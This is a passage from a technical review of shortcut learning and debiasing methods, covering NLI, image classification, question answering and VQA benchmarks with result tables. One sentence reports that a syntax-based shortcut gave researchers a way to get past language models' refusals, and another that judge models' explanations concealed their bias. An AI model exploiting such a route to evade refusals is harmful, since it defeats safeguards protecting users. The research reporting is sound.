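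Some of the rise may come from the loss of competition described in the worked example, where agreement with the object rose from 75% to 100% with no change in its weight. The rise on the synonym task is about the same size. But the loss of competition cannot explain all of it. On "sum numbers", reweighting and product of experts both eliminated the targeted shortcut, yet reliance on the hidden one ended at 0.904 with reweighting and 0.627 with product of experts. If only the competition had changed, the two figures should have been much closer.

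How much BERT relies on the hidden shortcut after debiasing depends heavily on how hard the task is. "Greater number" is easy for BERT because it requires only checking whether the first number in one sequence exceeds the first in the other, and on this task BERT's reliance on the hidden shortcut barely increased. On factorisation and common sense, BERT does no better than guessing on clean data. Once the targeted shortcut was gone, the hidden one was the only feature BERT could still use, and with reweighting and product of experts it followed that shortcut almost every time.

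In a separate test, Ravichander and colleagues left the hidden shortcut out of the data. Reweighting then raised accuracy on "greater number" from 86.7% to 95.5%, so debiasing can work when the core feature is easy to learn and no other shortcut is available. But accuracy on factorisation and common sense stayed close to 50%.

Wrong labels made the hidden shortcut more of a problem. When Ravichander and colleagues added them to the synonym data, models trained with reweighting and product of experts relied more on the hidden shortcut, while models trained ordinarily or with confidence regularisation relied more on the targeted one. DeBERTa-large, a bigger and newer model than BERT, behaved similarly on the three sentence tasks. Still, the datasets are small and artificial, with two shortcuts each, and in the main experiments the core feature always determines the label. The results show that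 a method can replace reliance on a named shortcut with reliance on an unnamed one, but not how often this happens in real data.

### UrbanCars, method by method

Li and colleagues tested more methods on more realistic images. They grouped the methods by the information that each one needs:

- general-purpose augmentation and regularisation, which need no information about shortcuts;
- augmentation aimed at a shortcut, which needs its type;
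- methods that need a shortcut label for every training image;
- methods that infer those labels from the behaviour of another model.

Their measure separates the two shortcuts. The *background gap* is the accuracy on images where only the background is misaligned minus the accuracy on the training mix. The *object gap* is the same for the object, and a combined gap covers images where both are misaligned. With ordinary training, ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored 97.6% on the training mix. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misaligned, 11.2 when only the object was, and 69.2 when both were. The combined loss is more than twice the sum of the other two, as one would expect if the model weighs the cues against each other.

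The table shows a selection of their results.

| Method | Information supplied | Accuracy, training mix | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | None | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Spectral decoupling | None | 97.3 | −15.0 | −3.6 | −36.1 |
| CF+F augmentation | Type of shortcut | 96.8 | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
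| Group DRO | Background labels | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Subsampling | Background labels | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Group DRO | Object labels | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling | Object labels | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Group DRO | Both sets of labels | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| EIIL, one epoch | Inferred labels | 95.5 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, two epochs | Inferred labels | 95.5 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |

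The clearest results come from methods given labels for only one of the shortcuts, as is usual outside a laboratory. Li and colleagues ran four such methods, first with only background labels, then with only object labels. The gap for the unlabelled shortcut widened in all eight runs, by 2 to 45 points. The largest increase came from subsampling, which discards images until every labelled group is the same size. Subsampling with object labels widened the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points.

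Yet accuracy on images where both cues mislead rose in all eight runs, from about 29% to between 31% and 70%. The log-odds table predicts both this improvement in the worst case and the wider gaps for the unnamed shortcut. It also predicts that, once the background carries no weight, misaligning the background as well as the object should make no difference. With subsampling on background labels, the object gap was 36.4 points and the combined gap was 35.8. Domain-independent training, which fits a separate classifier for each kind of background, gave 27.0 and 25.2. Much of the damage in these runs could therefore come from losing the background's support rather than from extra weight on the object. Group DRO, which kept some reliance on the labelled shortcut, fits this pattern less closely.

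Given labels for both shortcuts, group DRO narrowed all three gaps, but it also lost 6 points on the training mix.

Methods without any shortcut labels in training were less consistent. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, tripled the background gap. EIIL uses a briefly trained model to infer which groups an image belongs to, and its results depended on how long that model was trained. In ordinary training, the model learns to use the background first. After one pass through the data (an epoch), 82.6% of its answers agreed with the background and 60.6% with the object, but after a second pass the two figures were nearly equal. Inferring the groups from the one-epoch model reduced the background gap and more than doubled the object gap. Using the two-epoch model had the opposite effect.

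This part of the comparison had 12 runs, covering every method that trained without shortcut labels except Li and colleagues' own. Nine runs widened one of the single-shortcut gaps, though three of them, including CF+F, which edits the shortcut cues in the images, did so by less than one point. The remaining three runs widened neither gap. One of these used spectral decoupling, the remedy that *Gradient Starvation* proposes, which penalises large outputs so that an easy feature does not keep the model from learning others. It cut the object gap by two thirds but barely changed the background gap. Labels still played a part in these runs, because Li and colleagues decided when to stop each one by its worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images.

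### A shortcut that nobody had named

Li and colleagues also found a real shortcut in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, apparently the names of carton factories or their staff. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has a watermark, and ResNet-50 classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% for all classes.

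To test for the shortcut, Li and colleagues added a transparent watermark to every validation image to create ImageNet-W. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Every model they tested lost accuracy, by 10.7 points on average. Most versions of CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, lost only 4 to 5 points, but CLIP also became more accurate on watermarked cartons. The web images used to train one version of CLIP also include watermarked cartons.

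The watermark shortcut was unconceived, in the sense used earlier, until Li and colleagues described it, so nobody working from a list of known shortcuts would have targeted it. Researchers had already developed augmentations against two other ImageNet shortcuts, texture and background. Li and colleagues applied each of these to a ResNet-50 whose final layer they retrained. The watermark lowered the model's accuracy by 25.4 points with no augmentation, 25.9 with texture augmentation and 25.0 with background augmentation, so both augmentations had little effect on the unnamed shortcut.

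Li and colleagues count the watermark among the shortcuts that these augmentations amplify, but the evidence for that is thin. It comes mainly from the carton class, where adding a watermark raised accuracy by 36 points with either augmentation and by 30 points without. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the difference is three pictures. The ImageNet results are much stronger evidence that unnamed shortcuts persist than that they grow.

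### Naming every shortcut at once

Li and colleagues' remedy, *Last Layer Ensemble*, deals with several shortcuts together. It works as follows:

1. For each shortcut, the researchers choose an augmentation that disrupts it. On UrbanCars they swap backgrounds and objects between the two types of car. On ImageNet they add watermarks, repaint textures and replace backgrounds.
2. They train a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, and one more for unaltered images. All of these layers share the same underlying network.
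3. They train another classifier to recognise which kind of alteration an image has.
4. For a new image, this classifier's output determines how much each final layer contributes to the answer.

The separate layers are there because the augmentations can interfere with one another. Repainting the textures, for instance, can make a watermark more prominent.

On UrbanCars, the ensemble reduced the gaps to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both, and still scored 96.7% on the training mix. On ImageNet, it reduced the accuracy drop from the watermark to 6.2 points and also narrowed the texture and background gaps. With the final layers averaged equally instead of combined by the classifier from step 3, the watermark drop was 17.8 points.

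The ensemble needs no labels on individual images, but someone must specify how many shortcuts there are, what type each one is and how to alter it. Li and colleagues write that a method for unknown shortcuts would be more desirable, but that earlier theoretical work shows this to be impossible without some built-in assumption. Their three ImageNet augmentations match the three shortcuts they test, so the results don't show how the ensemble would handle a fourth.

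In one of Alavi's experiments with unnamed shortcuts, pictures of cats and dogs carried eight artificial shortcuts, and the training edits randomised four. Accuracy then fell by an average of 42 points on pictures where the only misleading shortcuts were among the other four. It dropped significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of such pictures and rose in none. Randomising four shortcuts gave no protection against the rest and removed cues that had kept some answers right.

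### Later tests and exceptions

An earlier experiment by Alavi used four shortcuts (a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint pattern) and trained networks on every possible combination of edits. When removing a shortcut significantly changed a group's accuracy, the linear theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in 97.6% of cases. A version of the theory that subtracts the removed shortcut's measured effect and keeps everything else fixed predicted the sizes of the changes with a correlation of 0.85. Loss of support therefore explains much of what happened in these networks, without any growth in the remaining shortcuts. The theory wrongly predicted that groups in which only removed shortcuts mislead would be unaffected. They lost 8.5 points because the networks had often misjudged the animal itself and the aligned shortcuts had corrected the answer.

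Alavi also reran many of the UrbanCars comparisons, with mixed results. JTT, which retrains a model with more weight on its early mistakes, nearly closed the background gap but widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4 points. EIIL, which had more than doubled the object gap in Li and colleagues' test, left it at 10.1. ShortcutProbe, a newer method that uses no shortcut labels, cut both the background and object gaps to about 3 points and raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 88.5%. So a method can improve on one shortcut without making the other worse, even when nobody has named either. But ShortcutProbe did not help on the hardest of Alavi's other benchmarks, where its worst-group accuracy was 32.7%, compared with 34.1% for ordinary training.

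Similar trade-offs occur in language models, including reward models. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) applied four debiasing techniques to ten language models, targeting one kind of social bias at a time, and measured stereotypes about race, religion, gender and profession. Reducing one kind of bias often made others worse. These techniques edit a finished model or its prompt rather than train a new model, so the mechanism may differ from the one in UrbanCars. The evidence from prompts alone is even weaker. In *Beacon* (2025), a small Llama model instructed not to be swayed by a user's emotions was still swayed by them, and it also made a new kind of error.

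The most encouraging exception comes from training on a much longer list of shortcuts. For *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 kinds of shortcut from image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. In one, the model mistakes a person walking with ski poles for a skier. The researchers trained two models that handle both images and text on most of these kinds, then tested them on kinds held out of training. The accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on the unseen kinds, where random guessing gets about 41%.

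This is direct evidence that training against named shortcuts can help with unnamed ones, at least when the list is long and varied. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The tempting answer is wrong in every shortcut question, so the model may partly have learned to avoid tempting answers, which would help on the test and hurt elsewhere. Mixing ordinary questions into the training made the drop smaller, and the model then scored 74.5% on ordinary questions and 64.8% on unseen kinds of shortcut. The unseen kinds also resemble the ones in training. About 70% of the collection involves either objects that often appear together or something that draws attention away from the right answer, so a held-out shortcut was usually a new instance of a familiar type.

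## Whether the gains carry over to other data

Developers usually debias a model to improve its performance on new data in general. A challenge set cannot show whether they succeeded, because it tests for the same bias that the method targets. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues demonstrated the problem by debiasing BERT against two biases, first separately and then together. One was word overlap, which HANS tests. The other was cues in the second sentence, which they tested on a "hard" part of MNLI containing the pairs that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the second sentence. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, from debiasing with product of experts.

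| Bias removed | HANS | Hard MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | +4.4 | +0.4 |
| Second-sentence cues | −1.5 | +1.7 |
| Both | +6.2 | +1.1 |

Each correction helped mainly on the test for the bias it targeted. The 1.5-point drop on HANS is smaller than the 1.9-point standard deviation between runs of the ordinary model, so removing second-sentence cues probably made no difference there.

A model can also do well on a challenge set by reversing the shortcut. If every test item with high overlap is a non-entailment, a model can get all of those items right by predicting non-entailment whenever overlap is high, which is no closer to solving the task than the original shortcut. HANS guards against this by including items on which the overlap rule works. Cross-dataset tests are a better check, since neither the shortcut nor its reverse is sure to work on data collected by someone else.

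### Other inference datasets

Utama and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on four other inference datasets without adjusting any settings for them. They compared two versions of confidence regularisation. One used a bias-only model built on word overlap. The other used no information about overlap, and its bias-only model was a BERT trained briefly on a small sample of the data.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Told about overlap | Not told |
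|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2% | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| RTE | 63.6% | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 58.6% | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| SciTail | 65.4% | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Average change | | +0.4 | +1.1 |

These effects are small. On a test set of 1,000 sentence pairs, half a point is five pairs, and Utama and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between runs. SICK accounts for 3.0 of the 4.3 points that the version with no specified bias gained in total, and the version designed to correct for overlap did better on SciTail. A variant of the first method that gradually restores the weight of the suspect examples also gained on all four datasets, by 0.5 to 2.1 points, which makes the pattern a little more credible. The contrast with HANS is much clearer, since the overlap version gained 7.6 points there and an average of 0.4 elsewhere.

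Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found better transfer when they trained BERT on SNLI, corrected for cues in the second sentence, and tested it on twelve other datasets. Product of experts and a form of reweighting each improved accuracy on ten of them, by an average of 1.1 and 1.3 points respectively. The largest gain was 3.8 points, on SciTail. Neither method helped on the other two datasets, both parts of MNLI. The researchers had expected this because MNLI has much the same biases as SNLI.

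However, for each dataset they chose the strength of the correction from seven values, using labelled examples from that dataset. The ordinary model had no comparable setting to adjust. Their results therefore apply to a developer who has labelled data from the place where the model will be used, while Utama and colleagues' results apply to one who does not.

A bias-only model that takes the whole second sentence as input can learn any cue in it, including ones like "cat" that nobody had listed, whereas an overlap model uses only a handful of features. This difference may be another reason for the better transfer, though neither paper tests this.

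### Question answering with one bias or four

Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, compared correcting for one bias with correcting for several. The task was to find the answer to a question in a passage of text. They built four bias-only models:

- one that sees only the question word, such as "when" or "where";
- one that sees only the sentence most similar to the question;
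- one that sees the passage without the question;
- a small, weak network meant to catch simple patterns that the other three miss.

In Natural Questions, Wu and colleagues' largest training set, 65% of the examples were answered correctly by at least one of these models, and 23% by all four. Their method softens the training targets only for examples that all four models get right, and it softens them less when a bias is very common in the dataset. The table shows the change in the percentage of exactly correct answers after training on Natural Questions.

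| Correction | Natural Questions | Average of six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity only | −5.3 | +0.3 |
| All four biases, averaged | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| All four biases, Wu and colleagues' method | +1.3 | +2.4 |

In this work, the model debiased against a single bias did slightly better on other datasets, but it did 0.4 points worse when Wu and colleagues trained on five datasets at once. These results are milder than Utama and colleagues suggest when they cite the work as finding that such models do significantly worse on other datasets.

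Sentence similarity was also the worst of the four biases to correct for alone. Wu and colleagues' other results imply that correcting for any one of the remaining three raised accuracy on other datasets by 1.5 to 2.0 points, most of the full method's gain. However, all four single-bias corrections reduced accuracy on Natural Questions itself by 1 to 5 points. One likely reason is that they weaken too much of the training data. The sentence-similarity model answers 51% of the examples correctly, so correcting for it affects about half the dataset, compared with less than a quarter for the full method.

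Like confidence regularisation, the method uses a teacher model, and some of the gain comes from this teacher and has little to do with bias. When a version based on reweighting was trained on the plain labels instead of the teacher's predictions, its performance on other datasets fell by 1.95 points, more than the 1.72 points it had gained.

Wu and colleagues also predicted that debiasing should not help under two conditions. One is when the training data has little of the bias. They tested this on NewsQA, where all four bias-only models succeed on just 1% of examples, and debiasing changed accuracy on other datasets by +0.5 points in one version and −0.1 in the other. The other condition is when the new data has the same bias as the training data, so the shortcut still works. On RelExt, one of the six other test sets, the sentence-similarity model gets 58% right, compared with 15 to 26%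 on the other five, and debiasing helped least there. One dataset is weak evidence for each condition, but the second also fits Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' failure to improve on MNLI.

### Visual question answering

The gap between a challenge set and other data is largest in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image. The model can often guess the answer from the first words of the question. In the standard dataset, VQA v2, "tennis" is a good guess for any question that begins "What sport". To test for this shortcut, researchers rearranged the data into VQA-CP, in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets.

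Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed how easy VQA-CP is to exploit. Answers that are common in its training set are roughly those that are rare in its test set, so they wrote a program that ignores the image, uses only the first few words of the question, and picks an answer at random, favouring those that were rare in training. It got 83% of yes/no questions and 49% of number questions right, while the best published methods in their comparison got 73% and 31%. The program scored close to zero on all other questions.

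Most of the published methods also relied on knowing how the test set was made, either openly or because researchers had chosen their settings on the test set itself. Researchers usually measured ordinary accuracy after retraining the model on VQA v2, which has more balanced answers, and this made it hard to see how much accuracy the methods lost. Teney and colleagues tried a simple method that penalises the model for giving the right answer when the question comes with a random image. It raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 38.8% to 55.4% and, after retraining on VQA v2, seemed to lose only 2.7 points of ordinary accuracy, but on held-out data from the VQA-CP training set it lost 10.5 points. A weaker setting raised accuracy by 2 points on the questions that are hard to guess, but lowered it by 2.3 points on the same kind of question in the held-out data.

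Two later benchmarks test for shortcuts beyond the question type. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, automatically searched the VQA v2 training data for combinations of question words and objects in the image that predict an answer. They found about 1.12 million such rules, around 90% of which combine words with objects. One rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right 98% of the time in training, but it fails when somebody asks which sport the field in the background is for. Their benchmark, VQA-CE, consists of 63,298 questions on which every rule that applies gives a wrong answer.

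In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) built VQA-VS, which has nine test sets, each for a different kind of shortcut. Each shortcut relies on a cue, which can be the question type, a keyword, an object in the image, or a combination of these. Each test set contains questions whose answers are rare for its cue. Si and colleagues chose all settings on ordinary validation data to avoid the mistake that Teney and colleagues had pointed out.

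The table compares the gains on VQA-CP with those on the newer benchmarks, in points relative to UpDown, the standard model that most of these methods build on. Every method except LXMERT aims to stop the model from guessing the answer from the question alone.

| Method | Change on VQA-CP | Newer benchmark | Change there |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | +4.5 | VQA-CE | −1.7 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | +12.3 | VQA-CE | +0.4 |
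| Learned-mixin with penalty | +10.4 | VQA-VS | −1.0 |
| Learned-mixin with edited examples (CSS) | +19.2 | VQA-CE | +0.5 |
| Random images | +15.6 | VQA-CE | +0.5 |
| SSL | +16.0 | VQA-VS | −1.2 |
| LPF, strong setting | +14.1 | VQA-VS | −3.5 |
| LPF, weak setting | +10.5 | VQA-VS | −1.8 |
| LXMERT (pretrained, no debiasing) | +5.6 | VQA-VS | +6.9 |

Methods that gained 10 to 19 points on VQA-CP changed by between −3.5 and +0.5 points on the broader tests. LPF was tested at two settings, which control how strongly it holds the model back from learning common examples. The stronger setting did better on VQA-CP but worse on VQA-VS. The CSS version of learned-mixin, which had the largest gain on VQA-CP, lost 14.6 points on the VQA v2 questions that at least one of the mined rules answers correctly.

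Learned-mixin gained only 0.9 points on the VQA-VS test set for question type, the shortcut it was designed to remove. Much of the original gain on VQA-CP therefore probably came from the way that benchmark was built. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the methods, since the newer benchmarks use training data from VQA v2, whose designers had already balanced many of the answers and so left less question bias to remove. Si and colleagues also tried a variant of learned-mixin whose bias-only model reads the whole question. This variant improved on all five test sets that involve keywords, but by less than one point each.

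### The case for broader training

LXMERT, the one clear success in the table, has no debiasing. Its developers had pretrained it on a large collection of images and text, and it beat every debiased model on all nine VQA-VS test sets. Dancette and colleagues also found that ViLBERT, another pretrained model, scored 5.3 points above UpDown on VQA-CE. In question answering, Wu and colleagues' ordinary model averaged 34.0% on the six other datasets after training on Natural Questions alone and 44.1% after training on five datasets together. That is about four times the gain from their best debiasing method. Debiasing the model trained on all five still added a little over one point.

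These results support a reasonable argument against correcting for named biases. A shortcut that works in one dataset often fails in another, so a model trained on many sources is less likely to learn it, even if nobody knows the shortcut exists. Since today's models train on far more data than LXMERT did, the 2020 corrections for named biases might now be mostly unnecessary.

The accuracy gains are weaker evidence about shortcuts than they seem. LXMERT beat UpDown by 7.0 points on ordinary VQA-VS questions and by 6.9 on the nine shortcut tests, so the gap between the two kinds of test was nearly the same for both models, at 18.4 points for UpDown and 18.5 for LXMERT. By this measure, pretraining made the model more accurate on both kinds of test without making it less dependent on the shortcuts. On VQA-CE, the gap did narrow, from 42.8 to 41.3 points.

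Making models larger does not reliably help either. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) inserted misleading cues into questions for models that reason step by step before they answer. Larger models in the same family kept their original answers more often, but the share of answers that switched to the one suggested by the cue fell only from about 27% to 20%. In their survey, Song and colleagues found that larger models are often more prone to shortcuts. They suggest this may be because larger models are better at learning new patterns from the examples in a prompt, including any shortcut the examples contain.

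### Shortcuts in current models

Recent vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary text, still rely on shortcuts when tested on questions chosen to expose them. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 real questions in their collection, and all scored below the 41% expected from guessing. OpenAI's o3 got 29% right, compared with 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Warning GPT-4o to watch for misleading features raised its score from 16% to 42%, about the level expected from guessing.

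Those scores are weak evidence of how often shortcuts cause errors, because Yang and colleagues kept only the GPT-4o mistakes where adding the misleading feature to generated images sharply reduced a model's accuracy. GPT-4o made 11,225 mistakes on about 56,000 questions, and the final 124 are roughly 1% of those mistakes. The true share caused by shortcuts could be much higher, since the selection excluded any mistake unless both the model and the human reviewers attributed it to a shortcut.

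A simpler test is to remove the image and see whether the model can still answer. The results vary widely:

- *MIRAGE* (2026) found that four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept on average 70 to 80% of their benchmark accuracy without any images.
- Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, found almost the opposite with six smaller open models. On questions from existing benchmarks, these models scored 40 to 69% with the images and 5 to 9% without them.
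- *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found both patterns in the same three models. Scores on some tasks barely changed without images, while scores on others fell by up to 60 points. One model, Gemma4-31B, got every question right on a multiple-choice counting task without seeing a picture, apparently because the layout of the answer options never changed.

The *MIRAGE* figure includes lucky guesses. If a model scores 75% on questions with four options, guessing alone would still score about 25%, a third of that. More importantly, a model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. These tests mostly measure how easily the questions can be answered from the text alone, which depends on the benchmark at least as much as on the model.

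Singla and colleagues also had a model write new questions from the images alone, and all eleven models they tested did worse on these. GPT-5 mini, for example, fell from 61% to 33%. But the new questions were harder in general, and human reviewers had to correct 43% of the reference answers, so the drop is weak evidence of shortcuts.

Images that contradict common knowledge give a more direct test. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used pictures of 91 familiar animals with an extra leg, such as a five-legged dog, and asked models to count the legs. *CounterCount* (2026) applies the same idea to other features, such as ears and wheels, and cites several studies in which models gave the answer they had learned to expect instead of what the image showed. This shortcut comes from broad pretraining. A model learns that dogs have four legs from a huge amount of text and images, nearly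 all of it correct, so more data of the same kind would only strengthen the association.

Language models that grade other models' answers use shortcuts too. Marioriyad (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, added irrelevant labels to the answers that six such models were judging. The models favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and answers labelled as new over those labelled as old. Their explanations almost never mentioned the labels, so a developer reading them would not have discovered the bias.

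Researchers are also still finding shortcuts that were not on any earlier list. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate particular sentence structures with particular subjects, and do worse when a familiar structure appears with a different subject. The same weakness gave the researchers a new way to get past a model's refusals. The evidence is less certain for GPT-4o and Llama 4, because outsiders cannot check whether they were trained on the dataset where the researchers found the pattern.

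## Inferring the bias from a weak model's mistakes

Known-bias methods cannot target a shortcut that nobody has described, but most of their components work without a description. Product of experts, for instance, only needs an auxiliary model that gets bias-aligned examples right and bias-conflicting ones wrong. The most common bias-agnostic methods get such a model by using a small one, training it on little data or stopping its training early, and they assume that it has learned mostly shortcuts. Its mistakes should then identify the bias-conflicting examples, even if nobody has named the bias.

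### Why a poor model might learn mainly shortcuts

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested this assumption on handwritten digits. They gave each digit from 0 to 9 its own colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit got only 50% right on test images with unrelated colours, compared with 96% after training on unbiased images. But when the task was to name the colour, and the digit was the shortcut, accuracy stayed at almost 100%. The correlation was equally strong in both cases, so the network relied on it only when the shortcut was easier to learn than the task.

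The order of learning also differed. When colour was the shortcut, the loss on bias-aligned images soon fell to almost zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only later. When the digit was the shortcut, the two losses were almost indistinguishable.

Utama and colleagues found a similar result in text. They added a number to the second sentence in 30% of MNLI's training pairs, and in up to 90% of those pairs the number indicated the correct label. Early in training, BERT scored about 100% on test pairs whose number indicated the correct label and close to zero on pairs whose number indicated a wrong one.

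These shortcuts were artificial and very easy to learn. To see what a weak model learns from real data, Sanh and colleagues trained TinyBERT, a two-layer network with 4 million parameters, on all of MNLI. It reached 67% accuracy, against 84.5% for BERT. They sorted 1,000 training pairs that it had misclassified with high confidence. In 43% of them, TinyBERT had predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation. For example, it predicted that "Jon didn't say anything" contradicted a sentence in which Jon "stood in silence". In another 43%, it had predicted entailment and the two sentences shared at least five words.

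The small network had rediscovered the two best-known shortcuts in MNLI without any hint, but this is limited evidence that it would find unknown ones. Strong, simple patterns are easy for small networks to learn and for people to notice, so we would expect both to find the same shortcuts. A shortcut that people have missed may be subtler, and a small network could miss it too. The remaining 14% of the errors fit neither pattern, and Sanh and colleagues left other possible biases, such as the gloomy words they had noticed, for future work.

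### Turning mistakes into a training signal

The methods differ in how they weaken the auxiliary model and in what they pass on to the main one. Utama and colleagues limit the data, training a copy of BERT for three epochs on 2,000 random MNLI pairs and then running it on the rest of the training set. The probability it assigns to each correct label replaces *b* in the equations for reweighting, product of experts or confidence regularisation, and those methods need no other changes.

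The repetition matters because the method relies on the copy being overconfident. After one pass through 5,000 pairs, the copy gave most of its predictions a probability of about 40%, barely above the 33% of a pure guess, so its output hardly distinguished one pair from another. Three passes through 2,000 pairs made it overconfident. Utama and colleagues chose the sample size and number of passes using only training data. Their rule was that the copy should get 60 to 70% of unseen training examples right, and over 90% of its predictions should have a probability above 0.9.

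Sanh and colleagues limit the size of the weak model instead. They train TinyBERT on the whole training set, then combine its frozen predictions with BERT's in a product of experts. In one variant, they add the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3 so that BERT can still learn from the examples TinyBERT classifies correctly.

Learning from Failure, the method of Nam and colleagues, trains two full-sized networks side by side and makes one of them worse through its loss. If *p* is the probability that this biased network gives the correct label, its loss is

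loss = (1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*, with *q* = 0.7

The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by *p*^*q*. An example at 95% keeps 96% of its usual gradient, while an example at 10% keeps only 20%. The biased network therefore gets better at what it already finds easy and learns little from its mistakes. The other network, the one to be debiased, trains with a weight on each example:

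weight = biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + debiased network's loss)

Both losses here are ordinary cross-entropy. If the debiased network gives the correct label a probability of 60%, the weight is 0.09 when the biased network gives that label 95%, and 0.85 when the biased network gives it 5%.

The method fails without the special loss. When the biased network was trained on the coloured digits with ordinary cross-entropy, the debiased network reached 49.9% accuracy, about the same as ordinary training, compared with 74.0% for the full method. An ordinarily trained network also learns some of the digits themselves, so its mistakes are less informative about colour.

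*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs and lists every training example it gets wrong. It then trains a new model on the same data, with each listed example repeated a fixed number of times. Neither model needs a special loss.

Other methods use the mistakes to infer groups. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) starts with a reference model that has already been trained, usually in the ordinary way. It searches for a way to split the training data into two groups that makes the model's output as inconsistent as possible, meaning that the same output goes with different labels in different groups. Suppose the reference model uses only the background, and 100 bird pictures with water in the background show 95 waterbirds and 5 landbirds. Putting the 95 in one group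 and the 5 in the other gives the greatest inconsistency, because water then always goes with a waterbird in one group and never in the other. The inferred groups replace human group labels in group DRO or a similar method. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, EIIL improved worst-group accuracy by 18% over ordinary training.

DebiAN, a 2022 method, also looks for groups but does not start from a finished model. *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) describes it as alternating between training a "discoverer" of biases and training the main classifier.

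### Results on challenge sets

The table gives accuracy for the models of Sanh and colleagues, averaged over six training runs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, overlap gives the right answer | HANS, overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| TinyBERT | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| BERT, product of experts with TinyBERT | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| The same, plus the ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

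TinyBERT almost always follows word overlap, so it is a good substitute for a hand-built overlap model. Debiasing with it raised BERT's accuracy by about 30 points where overlap misleads, but lowered it by 3 points on MNLI and 17 on the HANS items where overlap works. Adding the ordinary loss recovers most of the lost accuracy but removes about half of the gain.

Utama and colleagues compared each known-bias method with a version that used their briefly trained copy. They also tested two other tasks, FEVER and PAWS. In FEVER, the model predicts whether evidence supports a claim, and the challenge set reduces cues in the claims that give away the answer. PAWS contains pairs of questions that share most of their words. Its scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, on the pairs that differ in meaning. The table gives the improvement in points over ordinary training.

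| Method | HANS, told / not told | FEVER, told / not told | PAWS, told / not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | +7.7 / +7.1 | +3.4 / +2.5 | +33.6 / +52.3 |
| Product of experts | +6.4 / +7.0 | +3.1 / +2.1 | +43.6 / +51.8 |
| Confidence regularisation | +7.6 / +6.2 | +3.1 / +3.0 | +13.3 / +15.5 |

On HANS, debiasing worked almost as well without specifying overlap as the bias. The larger gains on PAWS are less impressive than they look, because the models debiased this way became less likely to label questions as duplicates. With product of experts, their score for true duplicates in the ordinary Quora data fell from 87.9 to 77.4, compared with 84.3 when overlap was specified. Without overlap specified, the MNLI score was also 2.2 points lower. The briefly trained copy solves examples in more ways than an overlap model does, so the main model loses more of its training data.

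Other results from Sanh and colleagues favour the hand-built model. Product of experts with TinyBERT raised accuracy on the FEVER challenge set from 55.1% to 60.0%, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had raised it from 56.5% to 66.3% using a hand-built model that saw only the claim. After training on SNLI, the TinyBERT version gained about 4.5 points on each of two other datasets but lost 6 on the GLUE diagnostic set. It also lost 3 points on SNLI's hard test pairs, where the version with the hand-built model had gained 1.6.

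Liu and colleagues compared methods by worst-group accuracy for image classifiers and two text datasets. Classifiers trained on CelebA predict celebrities' hair colour, with gender as the shortcut. Those trained on CivilComments predict whether an online comment is toxic, with mentions of demographic groups as the shortcut.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
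| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
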